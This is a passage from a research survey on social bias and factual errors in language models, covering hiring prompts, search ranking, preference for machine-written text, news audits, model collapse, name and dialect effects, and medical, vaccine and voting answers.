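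The opposite approach makes a model less sensitive to race or gender. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* tested it on hiring. Earlier work had suggested that a simple instruction against bias was enough, but *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found that differences of up to 12% in interview rates appeared once the prompts included realistic details, such as a company's name and a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The remedy finds a direction v in the model's vectors that corresponds to race or gender and gives every candidate the same value along it. In simplified form, with v of length 1, the change is

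x′ = x − (v · x) v + c v

where x is the original vector and c is a fixed neutral value. The subtraction removes the information along v, and the last term keeps the vector within its usual range. The differences in interview rates fell below 2.5% in every scenario and usually below 1%, while the models largely kept their performance.

This method removes only what lies along the chosen direction. Trhlik and colleagues tested a related method that repeatedly removes such directions from BERT and the BabyLM models. Removing gender reduced overall bias, but removing race did not and made the models less accurate. They also cite earlier work in which more flexible classifiers could still recover bias after this kind of removal. A company that uses a closed model through an online interface cannot apply these methods because it has no access to the model's internal vectors or parameters.

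### The case for fixing the data and the case for post-training

Thaler and colleagues argue for fixing the data because post-training left the differences between occupations in place, and they consider it costly and insufficient. The evidence on dialect strengthens their argument. Raters can penalise an insulting sentence about Black people, but they are unlikely to notice a small change in the probability of "lazy" after a tweet that never mentions race. Changing the corpus can weaken an association before the model learns it, even if raters would not notice its effects.

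Many companies rely on post-training, though few researchers argue outright that it is enough. *What Are They Filtering Out?* surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that interest in careful filtering had declined in favour of measures after pretraining. Post-training appeals to developers because it costs far less than repeating pretraining and they can revise it when they find a new fault. It also avoids deleting text by or about minorities. The survey cites a 2024 study in which removing toxic text made models worse at recognising toxicity, a skill needed for moderation.

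Post-training is most convincing as a remedy for overtly biased statements, as Llama 3 70B's answers to explicit questions show. It is a poor substitute for better data when the bias depends on cues that raters do not see. Better data would not be enough either, because post-training can introduce its own skew, as the rising share of women in OLMo 3's stories suggests. The BabyLM and OLMo 3 studies cannot show how much of the benefit of a balanced corpus would remain in a finished assistant, because the BabyLM models had no post-training to turn them into assistants and the OLMo 3 checkpoints all started from the same base model.

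## Search: how stored associations affect ranking and written answers

Many companies rely on post-training to correct biases and errors, but they mostly apply it to models that write text. Search systems also use smaller language models that only score pages, so even a carefully trained assistant may have to work from a skewed set of pages.

In a typical AI search system, a language model may first rewrite the user's query. A second model, called an encoder, turns the query and every page into vectors, and the system ranks the pages by how similar their vectors are to the query's. A slower model, called a re-ranker, may then read the query with each of the top hundred or so pages and reorder those pages. Finally, a chat model chooses which pages to use and writes an answer with citations. Each model stores associations in its own parameters, so these associations can affect the results at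 every step.

### How a neutral query can favour a stereotyped page

Using language models to rewrite search queries is common enough that Bigdeli, Hamidi Rad and colleagues (2026) re-examined the published methods in *A Reproducibility Study of LLM-Based Query Reformulation*. If a user types "career opportunities nurse", a model that associates nurses with women could expand this to "nursing careers for women with flexible hours", and every later step would then use a gendered query.

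The association can also enter through the vectors when the query stays as typed. The usual measure of similarity between a query vector q and a page vector d is the cosine:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

The dot product q · d multiplies the corresponding numbers in the two vectors and adds the results, and |q| and |d| are the vectors' lengths. Some systems use the dot product alone. Suppose that each vector has only three numbers, which stand for nursing, careers and gender, with positive gender values for women. (In real vectors, few of the numbers have such a clear meaning.) The encoder gives the nurse query the vector (2, 2, 0.6). The user did not mention gender, and the 0.6 comes from the encoder's training text, in which "nurse" often appeared near "she". The system then scores three pages that are identical except for one or two words:

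| Page | Vector | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why nursing is a great career for women | (2, 2, 1) | 8.6 | 0.99 |
| Why nursing is a great career for you | (2, 2, 0) | 8.0 | 0.98 |
| Why nursing is a great career for men | (2, 2, −1) | 7.4 | 0.85 |

The page for women ranks first and the page for men ranks last, although both answer the query equally well. If the query's third number were zero, those two pages would tie.

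The vectors in the nurse example are invented, but the query and pages are adapted from an existing test set. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff, 2026) used that set to study five small encoders. It contains 118 gender-neutral queries, with male, female and neutral versions of each page. Neutral pages tended to score highest, and male versions tended to score above female ones. The nurse example shows how an association can change a ranking, but the direction of the change is not typical of these results.

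Chen and colleagues copied vectors from one version's run into another's and found that the difference begins in the input vectors of words such as "women" and "men". In most of the encoders, a few attention components in the last layers then carry it into the page's final vector. Adding a gender direction to the output of these components moved scores towards male or female pages as intended. But the components also respond to words that the query and page share, so the change might also affect how well the encoder judges relevance.

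### Gender bias in rankers, 2020 and 2026

An early measurement came from Rekabsaz and Schedl (2020), in *Do Neural Ranking Models Intensify Gender Bias?*. They used 1,765 gender-neutral queries and MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million passages with real questions from Bing users and human judgments of relevance. For each ranker, they calculated

bias = average over queries of (share of top passages with a male word − share with a female word)

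For the top five passages, gender bias was 3.0 percentage points with the word-matching method BM25 and 5.9 points with a ranker based on BERT. The neural rankers reordered BM25's results, so the increase came from the reordering. For four of these rankers, starting from word vectors learned on other text instead of random ones increased the bias or left it unchanged in 53 of 64 comparisons, which is evidence that stored associations contributed. The bias is probably smaller in ordinary searches, because the researchers chose queries whose results leaned strongly towards one gender.

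Current encoders still store such associations. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested 20 job advertisements that stressed assertiveness and 20 that stressed cooperation. The titles of the assertive advertisements were closer to male terms than those of the cooperative ones, by 1.42 standard deviations with a Gemma encoder and 1.45 with a Qwen3 encoder.

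Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*, measured changes in rank, which are closer to what a recruiter sees. They used 4,019 invented freelancer profiles and made a second version of 669 of them that differed only in grammatical gender. Eleven encoders ranked the profiles for 200 project descriptions, and the table gives the results for four of these encoders. The direction score runs from −1 (every change of rank favours the masculine version) to 1 (every change favours the feminine version). The last column covers cases where at least one version reached the top ten.

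| Encoder | Average change of rank, English | Average change of rank, French | Direction, French | Both versions in top ten, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 (base) | 0.41 | 525 | −0.99 | 20% |
| Nomic Embed (v2) | 0.01 | 198 | −0.82 | 42% |
| Qwen3 (0.6B) | 0.46 | 106 | −0.22 | 83% |
| Arctic Embed (v2, large) | 0.04 | 114 | −0.04 | 74% |

Rankings in Dutch were as stable as those in English, while German and Spanish resembled French. Most of the large changes happened far below the positions a recruiter would read, but the top ten changed too (last column). Arctic Embed barely favoured either gender and found the most relevant profiles, so fairness need not reduce accuracy. Its rankings still changed when only the grammar differed, which is unfair to individuals even if the changes cancel out on average.

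The English result offers limited reassurance because the two English versions differed by only a few pronouns. Jouanneau and colleagues cite an earlier audit that found significant disparities after adding names associated with race and gender to English résumés. In French, gender changes job titles and adjectives, so part of the effect may come from shared wording, since a masculine profile has more tokens in common with a project description that names the job in the masculine.

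Audits that compare only vectors can mislead. Yadav (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, measured how similar an encoder's vectors were for biographies of men and women in the same profession. A naive significance test treated up to 290 million pairs of biographies as independent, although each biography appeared in thousands of pairs, and this made a trivial difference of 0.0046 look overwhelmingly significant. Training an encoder to imitate another model produced a much larger difference, lowering the average similarity from 0.776 to 0.599, but the effect was unstable and sometimes reversed when Yadav shifted all the vectors to a common centre.

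Encoders can also learn biases from the relevance judgments used to train them. Annotators judge only a small selection of pages. In *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*, Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026) found that the pages marked relevant tend to be self-contained summaries of mainstream topics, while niche or highly technical pages often go unjudged. Encoders trained on these judgments rank niche pages lower even when they are relevant. With BM25, the effect was weaker and less consistent.

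### Whether rankers favour machine-written text

In *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested whether neural rankers favour text written by language models. They had Llama 2 rewrite 5,183 scientific abstracts and 109,739 Wikipedia passages without changing the meaning, then mixed the rewrites with the originals. Human judges compared 50 pairs from each collection and found the two versions equally relevant in nearly every case.

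To compare the two sources, the team used the relative difference

Δ = (H − M) / [(H + M) / 2] × 100%

where H is a ranking score for the human-written passages and M the same score for the rewrites. For the top result, the score is the share of queries for which a relevant passage from that source came first. With TAS-B, a neural ranker, H was 20.0% and M was 31.7% on the scientific abstracts, so Δ was −45.3%. BM25 favoured the human originals, with a Δ of +23.9%, although it had no preference at the top position when ChatGPT wrote the rewrites. One re-ranker had a stronger preference for machine text, at −67.3%.

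Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced this result with the rankers they re-ran but found that it did not hold for neural rankers in general. All the rankers in the original test had been trained on MS MARCO. Contriever favoured human-written abstracts before that training (Δ = +19.9%) and machine-written ones afterwards (Δ = −25.5%). Before the training, E5 favoured machine-written text on the abstracts and human-written text on Wikipedia.

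Xion and Nejdl conclude that training on MS MARCO consistently shifts rankers towards machine text, but their top-result figures are more mixed. After training, the ranker favoured machine text in seven of the eight combinations of ranker and collection, but in three of the eight it had favoured machine text more strongly before training.

A larger comparison, *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026), supports the link with relevance judgments. It tested 13 rankers on 14 collections. The five trained mainly on relevance judgments tended to rank machine text higher on all 14 collections, though the difference was not always statistically significant. Results for the other eight were mixed. The machine text in all these experiments was rewritten from human passages, so the results do not show how rankers treat pages that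 a model wrote from scratch.

The cause of this preference is less certain. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) attributes it to low perplexity, meaning that a language model can easily predict the text. Huang and colleagues found that MS MARCO passages marked relevant have lower perplexity than the rest. Machine text also has lower perplexity, so a ranker could learn to treat predictable wording as a sign of relevance. But perplexity correlated only weakly with the rankers' scores, at −0.033 to −0.021. When Xion and Nejdl measured perplexity with the rankers' own encoders, the more predictable passage of a pair received the higher score only about half the time. Perplexity alone is a poor explanation, although machine text may share other features with the passages that annotators mark as relevant.

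### Choosing sources and resolving contradictions

The chat model that writes the answer may use different pages from those a conventional search engine would show. In *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025), 37% of the web domains in AI search results were absent from traditional search results. In *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, Dai, Cao and colleagues found that models tended to cite left-leaning news sources, which they attribute more to the outlet than to the article. A model's associations with an outlet's name come largely from training and can affect which sources it cites.

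*Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* found that telling three models who had written each page changed the quality of their citations by 3% to 18%, and that the models could favour pages labelled as human-written. A system may therefore rank machine-written pages highly but cite them less often if their authorship is disclosed.

A retrieved page can contradict what the model learned in pretraining. For example, a page might correctly place Roku's headquarters in San Jose when the model learned that they were in Los Gatos. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes this conflict from disagreement between two retrieved pages, and from inconsistency in the model's stored knowledge, where rewording a question changes the answer.

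Experiments differ on how often models follow a retrieved page that contradicts their stored answer. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced the correct answers in passages with wrong ones, and seven models ignored the altered passage about 47% of the time. Later experiments found that models usually follow a single contradicting page. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) argues that the setting explains much of the difference. A model that sees only the San Jose page tends to follow it. If it first sees text supporting Los Gatos and then the San Jose page, it tends to keep its stored answer. When many retrieved passages agree, models rely on memory much less. The 47% figure comes from old models, so it is a poor estimate for current systems.

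The page's content and wording also matter. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* lists coherence and assertiveness among the features that make a model more likely to follow a page when it sees only one. *Task Matters* (2025) found that models follow a page less when its claim is less plausible. They also did worse on every task that required knowledge when the expected answer contradicted what they had stored. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) cites work on the effects of the subject's prominence in the pretraining data and of how certain the page sounds. A model may therefore be more likely to follow a fluent, confident page that is out of date than a correct page that hedges.

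Li and colleagues' experiment with state-media articles showed that following the page is not always right, and stored knowledge can protect against such pages. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, put 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. The test compared whole products, so it does not show how much of the chatbots' advantage came from stored knowledge, better sources or post-training.

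### Errors of knowledge and errors of sourcing in news answers

A wrong answer and a wrong citation are separate faults, and an answer can have either or both. The Roku example gives four cases:

| Headquarters in the answer | Cited page | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Los Gatos | Gives San Jose | The model kept its stored answer or misread the page |
| Los Gatos | Gives Los Gatos | The page is out of date |
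| San Jose | Does not mention the headquarters | The answer is right but the citation does not support it |
| Los Gatos | Does not exist | The answer is wrong and the model invented the source |

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC ran one of the largest audits so far of AI assistants' answers about the news. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries checked answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers, serious sourcing problems in 31%, and major accuracy problems, such as invented details and outdated information, in 20%. The EBU was still citing the first two figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Gemini had significant problems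 in 76% of its answers, more than double the rate of the other assistants. The EBU (2025) attributes this largely to poor sourcing.

The shares of answers with sourcing and accuracy problems add up to 51%, so at least 6% of all answers must have had both. Perfect citations would still have left at least 14% of answers with a significant problem.

The 20% of answers with accuracy problems does not measure how often stored knowledge was wrong, because outdated information can come from the parameters or from an old page, and a model can invent a detail while summarising a correct one. Sourcing faults also have several causes. The BBC/EBU guide to these errors includes invented links, claims that a user cannot verify and articles credited to the wrong publisher. An auditor would have to ask the same question with the retrieved pages removed or replaced to find out whether an error came from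 stored knowledge. The audit also tested assistants from 2025, which newer models have since replaced.

### When machine-written pages enter later corpora

People publish what chatbots write, and web crawlers collect those pages, including any mistakes, for later training corpora. If a model invents a birthday for an obscure person and someone posts it, that page may be the only one in the next corpus that gives their date of birth.

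Rare content can also disappear. Suppose a fact appears once in a corpus of N documents. A model learns the corpus frequencies perfectly and writes the whole of the next corpus, which also has N documents. On average the fact appears once again, but the probability that it does not appear at all is

(1 − 1/N)^N ≈ 0.37

A fact that has disappeared cannot return, because it is missing from the next model's training text. If each new model trains only on its predecessor's output, the chance that the fact has vanished is about 73% after five rounds and 84% after ten. A fact that starts with ten mentions has about a 4% chance of vanishing within five rounds. Researchers call this kind of loss model collapse.

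The rule for picking tokens can speed up the loss even when the corpus is too large for chance to matter. Suppose 10% of stories about plumbers have a female plumber and each model generates text at a temperature of 0.7. If each new corpus consists entirely of the previous model's output, the share falls to 4.2% after one round, 1.1% after two and 0.2% after three. Keeping human-written text in the corpus limits the decline. If half of each corpus is human-written and has female plumbers in 10% of its stories, the share in the whole corpus settles at about 6%. Real corpora mix the output of many models with new human writing, so these figures illustrate how the loss works but can't be used to predict its speed.

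Rankers may add to the loss by making machine-written pages easier to find, and therefore more likely to be copied. They can also learn to prefer machine-written text by training on it. When Xion and Nejdl trained Contriever on human-written Wikipedia passages, it strongly favoured human text (Δ = +96.4%). When they trained it on Llama 2's rewrites of the same passages, it favoured machine-written text (Δ = −49.7%).

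## Conversation: how answers vary with the user and the subject

A search engine shows a list of pages, but a chat assistant usually gives one answer. That answer depends on the model's whole context, which can include the user's name, notes from earlier chats, the dialect or language of the question and a remark from ten messages earlier. Any of these may have associations in the training text that can change the answer to an unrelated question.

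### What a model can infer about a user

Some assistants have the user's name before the first question. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) describe in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* how ChatGPT stores names for use in later chats and how Inflection's chatbot Pi asks every user for one. Text about people called Melissa differs on average from text about people called Anthony, and pretraining carries this difference into the model's token probabilities. A name can therefore affect the answer without the model explicitly classifying Melissa as a woman.

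A simplified formula shows when a cue matters. Suppose a cue c affects the answer a to a question x only through the group g that it suggests:

p(a | x, c) = Σ p(g | c) p(a | x, g)

The sum runs over the possible groups. With only two groups, g and h, replacing cue c₂ with cue c₁ changes the probability of the answer by

p(a | x, c₁) − p(a | x, c₂) = [p(g | c₁) − p(g | c₂)] × [p(a | x, g) − p(a | x, h)]

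The first bracket measures how differently the two cues signal the group, and the second measures how much the answer depends on the group. Suppose "Melissa" signals a woman with probability 0.95 and "Anthony" with probability 0.05, and the model recommends nursing to 12% of women and 8% of men. The recommendation rates for the two names then differ by 3.6 percentage points. The difference is zero if the cues reveal nothing about the group or if both groups get the same advice.

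*Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI* (2026) examined models that are good at inferring a user's gender. All of them gave significantly stereotyped answers on at least two of three subjects (careers, science and power). The comparison left out models without this ability, so it cannot show that they are fairer.

The effect of a user's earlier remarks is harder to study because people of different genders also say different things. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 agreed with women's stated beliefs 19 percentage points more often than with men's, but the women and men had sent different messages, and the study describes its subgroup comparisons as exploratory. The language of a question is easier to vary. Waight and colleagues compared answers across languages to show that commercial models describe China's government more favourably in Chinese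 than in English.

### One prompt with two names

Researchers isolate a single cue by sending the same prompt twice and changing only that cue. Eloundou and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, give the example of "What is 44:4", sent with two different stored names. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4o mini described 44:4 as a ratio of adults to infants when the name was Melissa, and as a ratio of chromosomes to crossovers, a term from genetic algorithms, when the name was Anthony. Both answers were wrong. The finished model gave both users the same answer, that 44 divided by 4 equals 11.

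One pair of answers doesn't show that the name "Melissa" brought up infants because of a stereotype, since the system picks tokens at random and a second run might have given Melissa the chromosomes. Another of the study's prompts asked for five projects in "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose Anthony gets engineering projects 60% of the time and Melissa 50%. If each asks once, the chance that he gets engineering and she gets education is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. The chance of the reverse is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. The name accounts for only the difference, 10 percentage points, which is also the difference between the original rates. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of stereotyped pairs. Small changes in wording also matter. When they replaced "5" with "some" in the ECE prompt, the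 difference between the names disappeared.

The full study compared six OpenAI models on millions of chats, using names associated with two genders and four racial or ethnic groups. Another language model rated pairs of answers. On random English prompts, harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of pairs. The rate was highest for open-ended tasks, and GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2% when users asked for a story. Every other model stayed below 1% on all 66 tasks the team examined separately. Answer quality, such as accuracy and clarity, did not differ significantly by gender or race.

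Across the four models and tasks that the team compared, bias was roughly 3 to 12 times as large before reinforcement learning as in the finished model. This agrees with other evidence that post-training reduces stereotypes that raters can see. The results for race are less reliable, because the rating model's scores matched human ratings less closely for race than for gender. Swapping names also leaves out differences in how groups write and what they ask about. OpenAI tested its own products on private chats, so outsiders can't reproduce the study, although they can use the same method.

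*Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) applied a similar method to career advice from GPT-4 and a LLaMA model, with 30 prompts per identity. Every group received positive answers, but advice to older female immigrants was 0.39 standard deviations less positive in tone than advice to younger male immigrants. The p-value was 0.047, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and the study compared several pairs of identities, so chance could easily have produced one gap of this size.

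### A dialect from its tokens to the answer

A dialect, like a name, can change an answer through the group it suggests, but it can also make the question harder for the model to process. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) traces this second effect through each stage of a language model, using pairs of texts with the same meaning in Standard American English and African American Language.

The gap begins with the tokeniser, which may keep "building" as one token but split "buildin'" into three. In a set of paired tweets, African American Language needed an average of 0.07 more tokens per word than the American standard. Indian and Singaporean English needed fewer tokens than the standard, so not every dialect is at a disadvantage here.

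Yang then tokenised both versions one character at a time for nine models, which removes the difference in how words split. If tokenisation caused the accuracy gap, the gap should have shrunk. It widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant change overall, so the parameters must account for at least part of it.

All nine base models also predicted African American Language less well. Their loss was 0.56 higher per token, so they gave a typical token only about 57% of the probability that they gave a token in the standard version. Yang also calculated how each text would change the parameters if training continued. The updates from the African American Language and standard versions of the same problem had a similarity of 0.35, compared with 0.57 for two unrelated problems in Standard American English. But the measure responds strongly to spelling and word form, and randomly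 deleting 15% of the characters in a standard text lowered the similarity almost as much, to 0.36. The low similarity between versions therefore doesn't show that the models failed to connect their meanings.

Reward models did not consistently score either Standard American English or African American Language higher. Eight of ten showed a statistically significant difference, but the effects were small and changed direction with the subject. On average, the models scored Standard American English higher for problems about algorithms and African American Language higher for logic and planning. When Yang scored single tokens out of context, those found only in the African American Language texts received higher rewards than those found only in the Standard American English texts.

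Models' accuracy on problems in mathematics, algorithms, logic and planning was 3.09 percentage points lower when the questions were in African American Language than when they were in standard English. Misspelling or translating the standard version lowered accuracy by at most 1.23 points. The gap appeared in every model family tested, including GPT-5.5. The scarcity of African American Language in web corpora is a plausible cause, but Yang trained no models and so could not determine at which stage of training the gap arose. The gap is also separate from covert dialect bias, because a model can misread a question without stereotyping the person who asked it.

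### Medical advice for otherwise identical patients

When someone asks about symptoms, a detail about who they are can affect their care. Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested this in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, they gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that changed the patient's social or demographic description but not the clinical facts. The models produced more than 1.7 million answers.

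Nine language models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment more often for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other patients. They also recommended advanced imaging more often for high-income patients than for low- and middle-income ones. The pattern appeared in every model and remained after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Neither clinical reasoning nor established guidelines justified the differences.

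Some of these differences give a disadvantaged group more care, which may or may not help. Faster treatment could benefit a homeless patient, but an unnecessary invasive procedure carries risks. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three Chinese models, found that one of them, Qwen, recommended transfers more often for uninsured patients but gave lower estimates of women's need for pain medication. A transfer can bring a patient to a better hospital, but it can also harm the patient by delaying treatment.

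The matched design shows that the description changed the advice, but it doesn't show where the association came from. The mental health result probably comes from training text, because many documents discuss LGBTQIA+ people and mental illness together, often for good reason. A model that applies this association to a patient with a broken wrist makes a poor recommendation from text that may be accurate. Other errors come from text that was wrong. *Same child, different risk* cites a study in which four commercial models repeated debunked claims about racial differences in medicine. Older medical texts repeated such claims consistently, which makes them coherent errors.

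In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) tested a newer model, GPT-5, on 500 emergency cases with 32 patient descriptions and an unlabelled version for comparison. Its recommendations varied with the description at least as much as GPT-4o's and seemed worse on several measures. Both studies used written cases rather than conversations. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, Omar's group plans to simulate multi-step clinical conversations.

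### Vaccine questions

Some errors affect every user who asks about a subject. *Assessment of vaccine information accuracy across large language models* (Siebielec and Raciborski, 2026) reports a March 2026 test of four free assistants on 90 multiple-choice questions, asked in Polish and taken from a Polish public health website. Gemini answered 88 correctly (98%), DeepSeek 87, Copilot 83 and ChatGPT 77 (86%). Gemini and DeepSeek did significantly better than ChatGPT, but the other differences could be due to chance.

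All four assistants chose a wrong description of the chickenpox vaccine. Copilot ran on a version of ChatGPT, so errors that those two share may come from the same model. But even if ChatGPT and Copilot always failed together, the chance that unrelated errors would produce a question all four missed would be less than 1%. A common cause is more likely, such as a claim that many web pages repeat, an unusually difficult question or a fault in the answer key. ChatGPT and Copilot also missed a question about recent changes to Poland's vaccination schedule. Outdated training text or a failure to find the current schedule could explain that error.

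Models may answer more accurately on subjects that appear more often in their training text, and their accuracy on different vaccines partly supports this explanation. Chen, Wass and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models on multilingual vaccine knowledge*, tested 13 somewhat older models on 1,886 questions in English, Spanish and Chinese. The models averaged 90.5% on influenza vaccines but 76.4% on dengue, which people discuss less. However, they scored 77.7% on pneumococcal vaccines, which many children receive routinely, so exposure is not the whole explanation. In a sample of 150 wrong answers, about half made a general statement that ignored a condition specific to the vaccine. A model can make this mistake even if its training text states the rule correctly.

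Scores were also higher in English (86.0%) than in Chinese (80.0%), but the two languages had different questions. When Chen and colleagues compared 100 matched questions, neither GPT-4o nor DeepSeek-V3 did significantly better in English than in Chinese. Much of the gap may therefore have come from the choice of questions.

Models did best on questions about common misconceptions, at 93.0%. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions* (Reis, Bayer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a user's stated belief could weaken such corrections. The researchers gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 two prompts for each of 11 vaccine myths. One asked whether the myth was true, and the other asserted that experts agreed with it and asked for supporting evidence. Two medical experts judged that all 66 answers refuted the myth. All three models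 wrote less readable answers when the user seemed convinced, so the people who most need a correction may find it hardest to follow. The researchers worked for Pfizer, which makes vaccines, and they tested single prompts, which put less pressure on a model than a long argument would.

### Voting rules in English and Spanish

Voting rules are a harder test for language models than vaccine myths. States United's *AI and Elections* points out that registration deadlines, polling places and postal voting procedures vary within the United States and change with every election cycle. Much of the web text about them is therefore out of date or applies elsewhere.

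*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports a test of seven AI products before the November 2026 midterms. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step. The error rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. NPR reported the findings in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). Anthropic responded that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive (Bot Mutiny, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms*, 2026). The nonprofit behind the test said its own comparison with the web version gave similar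 results.

A matched study of six models gives more evidence about the causes. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), writing for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, asked the same questions about ten US states in English and Spanish. The models could search the web and included GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In each language, every model answered 150 practical questions and 50 leading questions based on false or misleading claims, for a total of 2,400 answers.

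| Answers across all six models | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Practical questions: accurate and complete | 71% | 55% |
| Practical questions: outdated or wrong | 12% | 18% |
| Leading questions: refuted the claim | 91% | 89% |

Every model did worse on the practical questions in Spanish. GPT-5.5's share of accurate and complete answers fell from 89% in English to 82% in Spanish, and that of Meta's Muse Spark fell from 61% to 38%. Most of the decline came from omissions, such as a missing deadline. Results on the leading questions were almost the same in both languages, and Muse Spark refuted more claims in Spanish (82%) than in English (76%). That difference is three answers out of 50, and each prompt was run only once, so it is weak evidence that Spanish speakers had an advantage.

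Outdated text can explain some of the errors. Minnesota changed its law in 2024 to let any adult US citizen witness an absentee ballot, but models often gave the earlier, stricter rule. In Pennsylvania, a 2025 court ruling established that a missing or incorrect date on the envelope was not enough to reject a postal ballot, but all six models gave the old rule in at least one language. Pages written over many years state the earlier rules, and the models could have drawn on them in training or during a search.

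Other errors have different causes. Answers without citations, which the model had probably written without searching, were complete only about a third of the time, and less than a tenth of the time in Spanish. Models also left out facts that they could give when asked directly, so gaps in the training text cannot explain these omissions. In Utah, for example, postal voters must supply four digits of an identification number, but officials can still count a ballot without them if the signature matches. When asked about this rule, models mentioned the signature check in 10 of 12 answers. They mentioned it in only 4 of 36 answers to other questions about postal voting where it was relevant.

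Retrieval can also introduce errors. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) analysed more than 3,000 guides for addresses across the country. Many mistakes came from cited websites with incorrect information that seemed to be partly AI-written. ChatGPT listed a US Senate race in Missouri that did not exist.

A voter's earlier remarks can also change whether an assistant gives political advice. Bot Mutiny describes an NPR test in which five chatbots first declined to recommend candidates in New York. After two or three prompts, in some of which the user mentioned being in a hurry, four of them listed candidates for a liberal and a conservative voter, but none did for an independent. The lists matched the voters' stated preferences, so they are not evidence of stereotyping.

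### Why users seldom notice

An outdated deadline reads just like a correct one. De la Fuente and colleagues found that models often gave definite answers when the rule depended on circumstances or had recently changed. Search results might show the old deadline next to the new one, which would prompt the user to check. A chat assistant that gives only one deadline removes this warning. An omission is even harder to detect, because a voter who has never heard of Utah's signature check has no reason to ask about it.

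Differences in the answers that users get are almost impossible to see from one conversation. In the ECE example, Anthony gets engineering projects 60% of the time and Melissa 50% of the time. If the two compare their answers, they find different subjects half of the time, but two users called Melissa would also get different subjects half of the time by chance. Audits need large samples because the effect of the name is visible only across many answers.

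An auditor may not see the answers a particular user sees either. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) cites a finding that the same prompt can produce different answers in a real user's ChatGPT or Gemini session than in a fresh call to the model, because the chat product personalises its answers. The Polish vaccine test used assistants without a login, and the study of vaccine myths used a cleared chat history, so both measured the answers a new user would receive.

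## Recommendation: why well-known items are favoured

Someone who asks a chatbot for a good face cream has no official answer to check the recommendation against. The model may name a famous brand only because it learned from far more text about that brand than about others. Well-known items are often good, so researchers use the term popularity bias only when a preference for them goes beyond what their quality or fit to the user justifies.

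### Three ways to recommend with a language model

Conventional recommenders usually use collaborative filtering, which learns from records of what each person bought, watched or clicked on. If many people who watched *Training Day* also watched *S.W.A.T.*, the system suggests one to people who have watched the other, without using any information about plots or actors.

A language model first learns from text, and developers use it for recommendation in three ways. It can rank a list of items placed in its context, name items from memory, as a chatbot does when a user asks for a film, or turn descriptions of users and items into vectors for a conventional recommender. Developers often use users' histories to fine-tune models that name items, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Towards Fair Large Language Model-based Recommender Systems without Costly Retraining*. The same parameters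 then hold associations from both text and clicks.

Knowledge from text is a poor substitute for some of the information in users' clicks. In *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation*, Hu (2025) tested dozens of models. The best score was 75% for identifying products or films that the same people tend to choose together, such as a display cable and a USB extension cable. It was only 13% for matching users with items, where vectors learned from behaviour determined the correct match.

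Models that name items from memory do not always favour popular items more than conventional systems do. In *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations*, Di Palma, Biancofiore and colleagues (2026) gave two older ChatGPT models lists of what users liked and asked for recommendations. The table shows the average number of times people in each dataset had chosen the recommended items.

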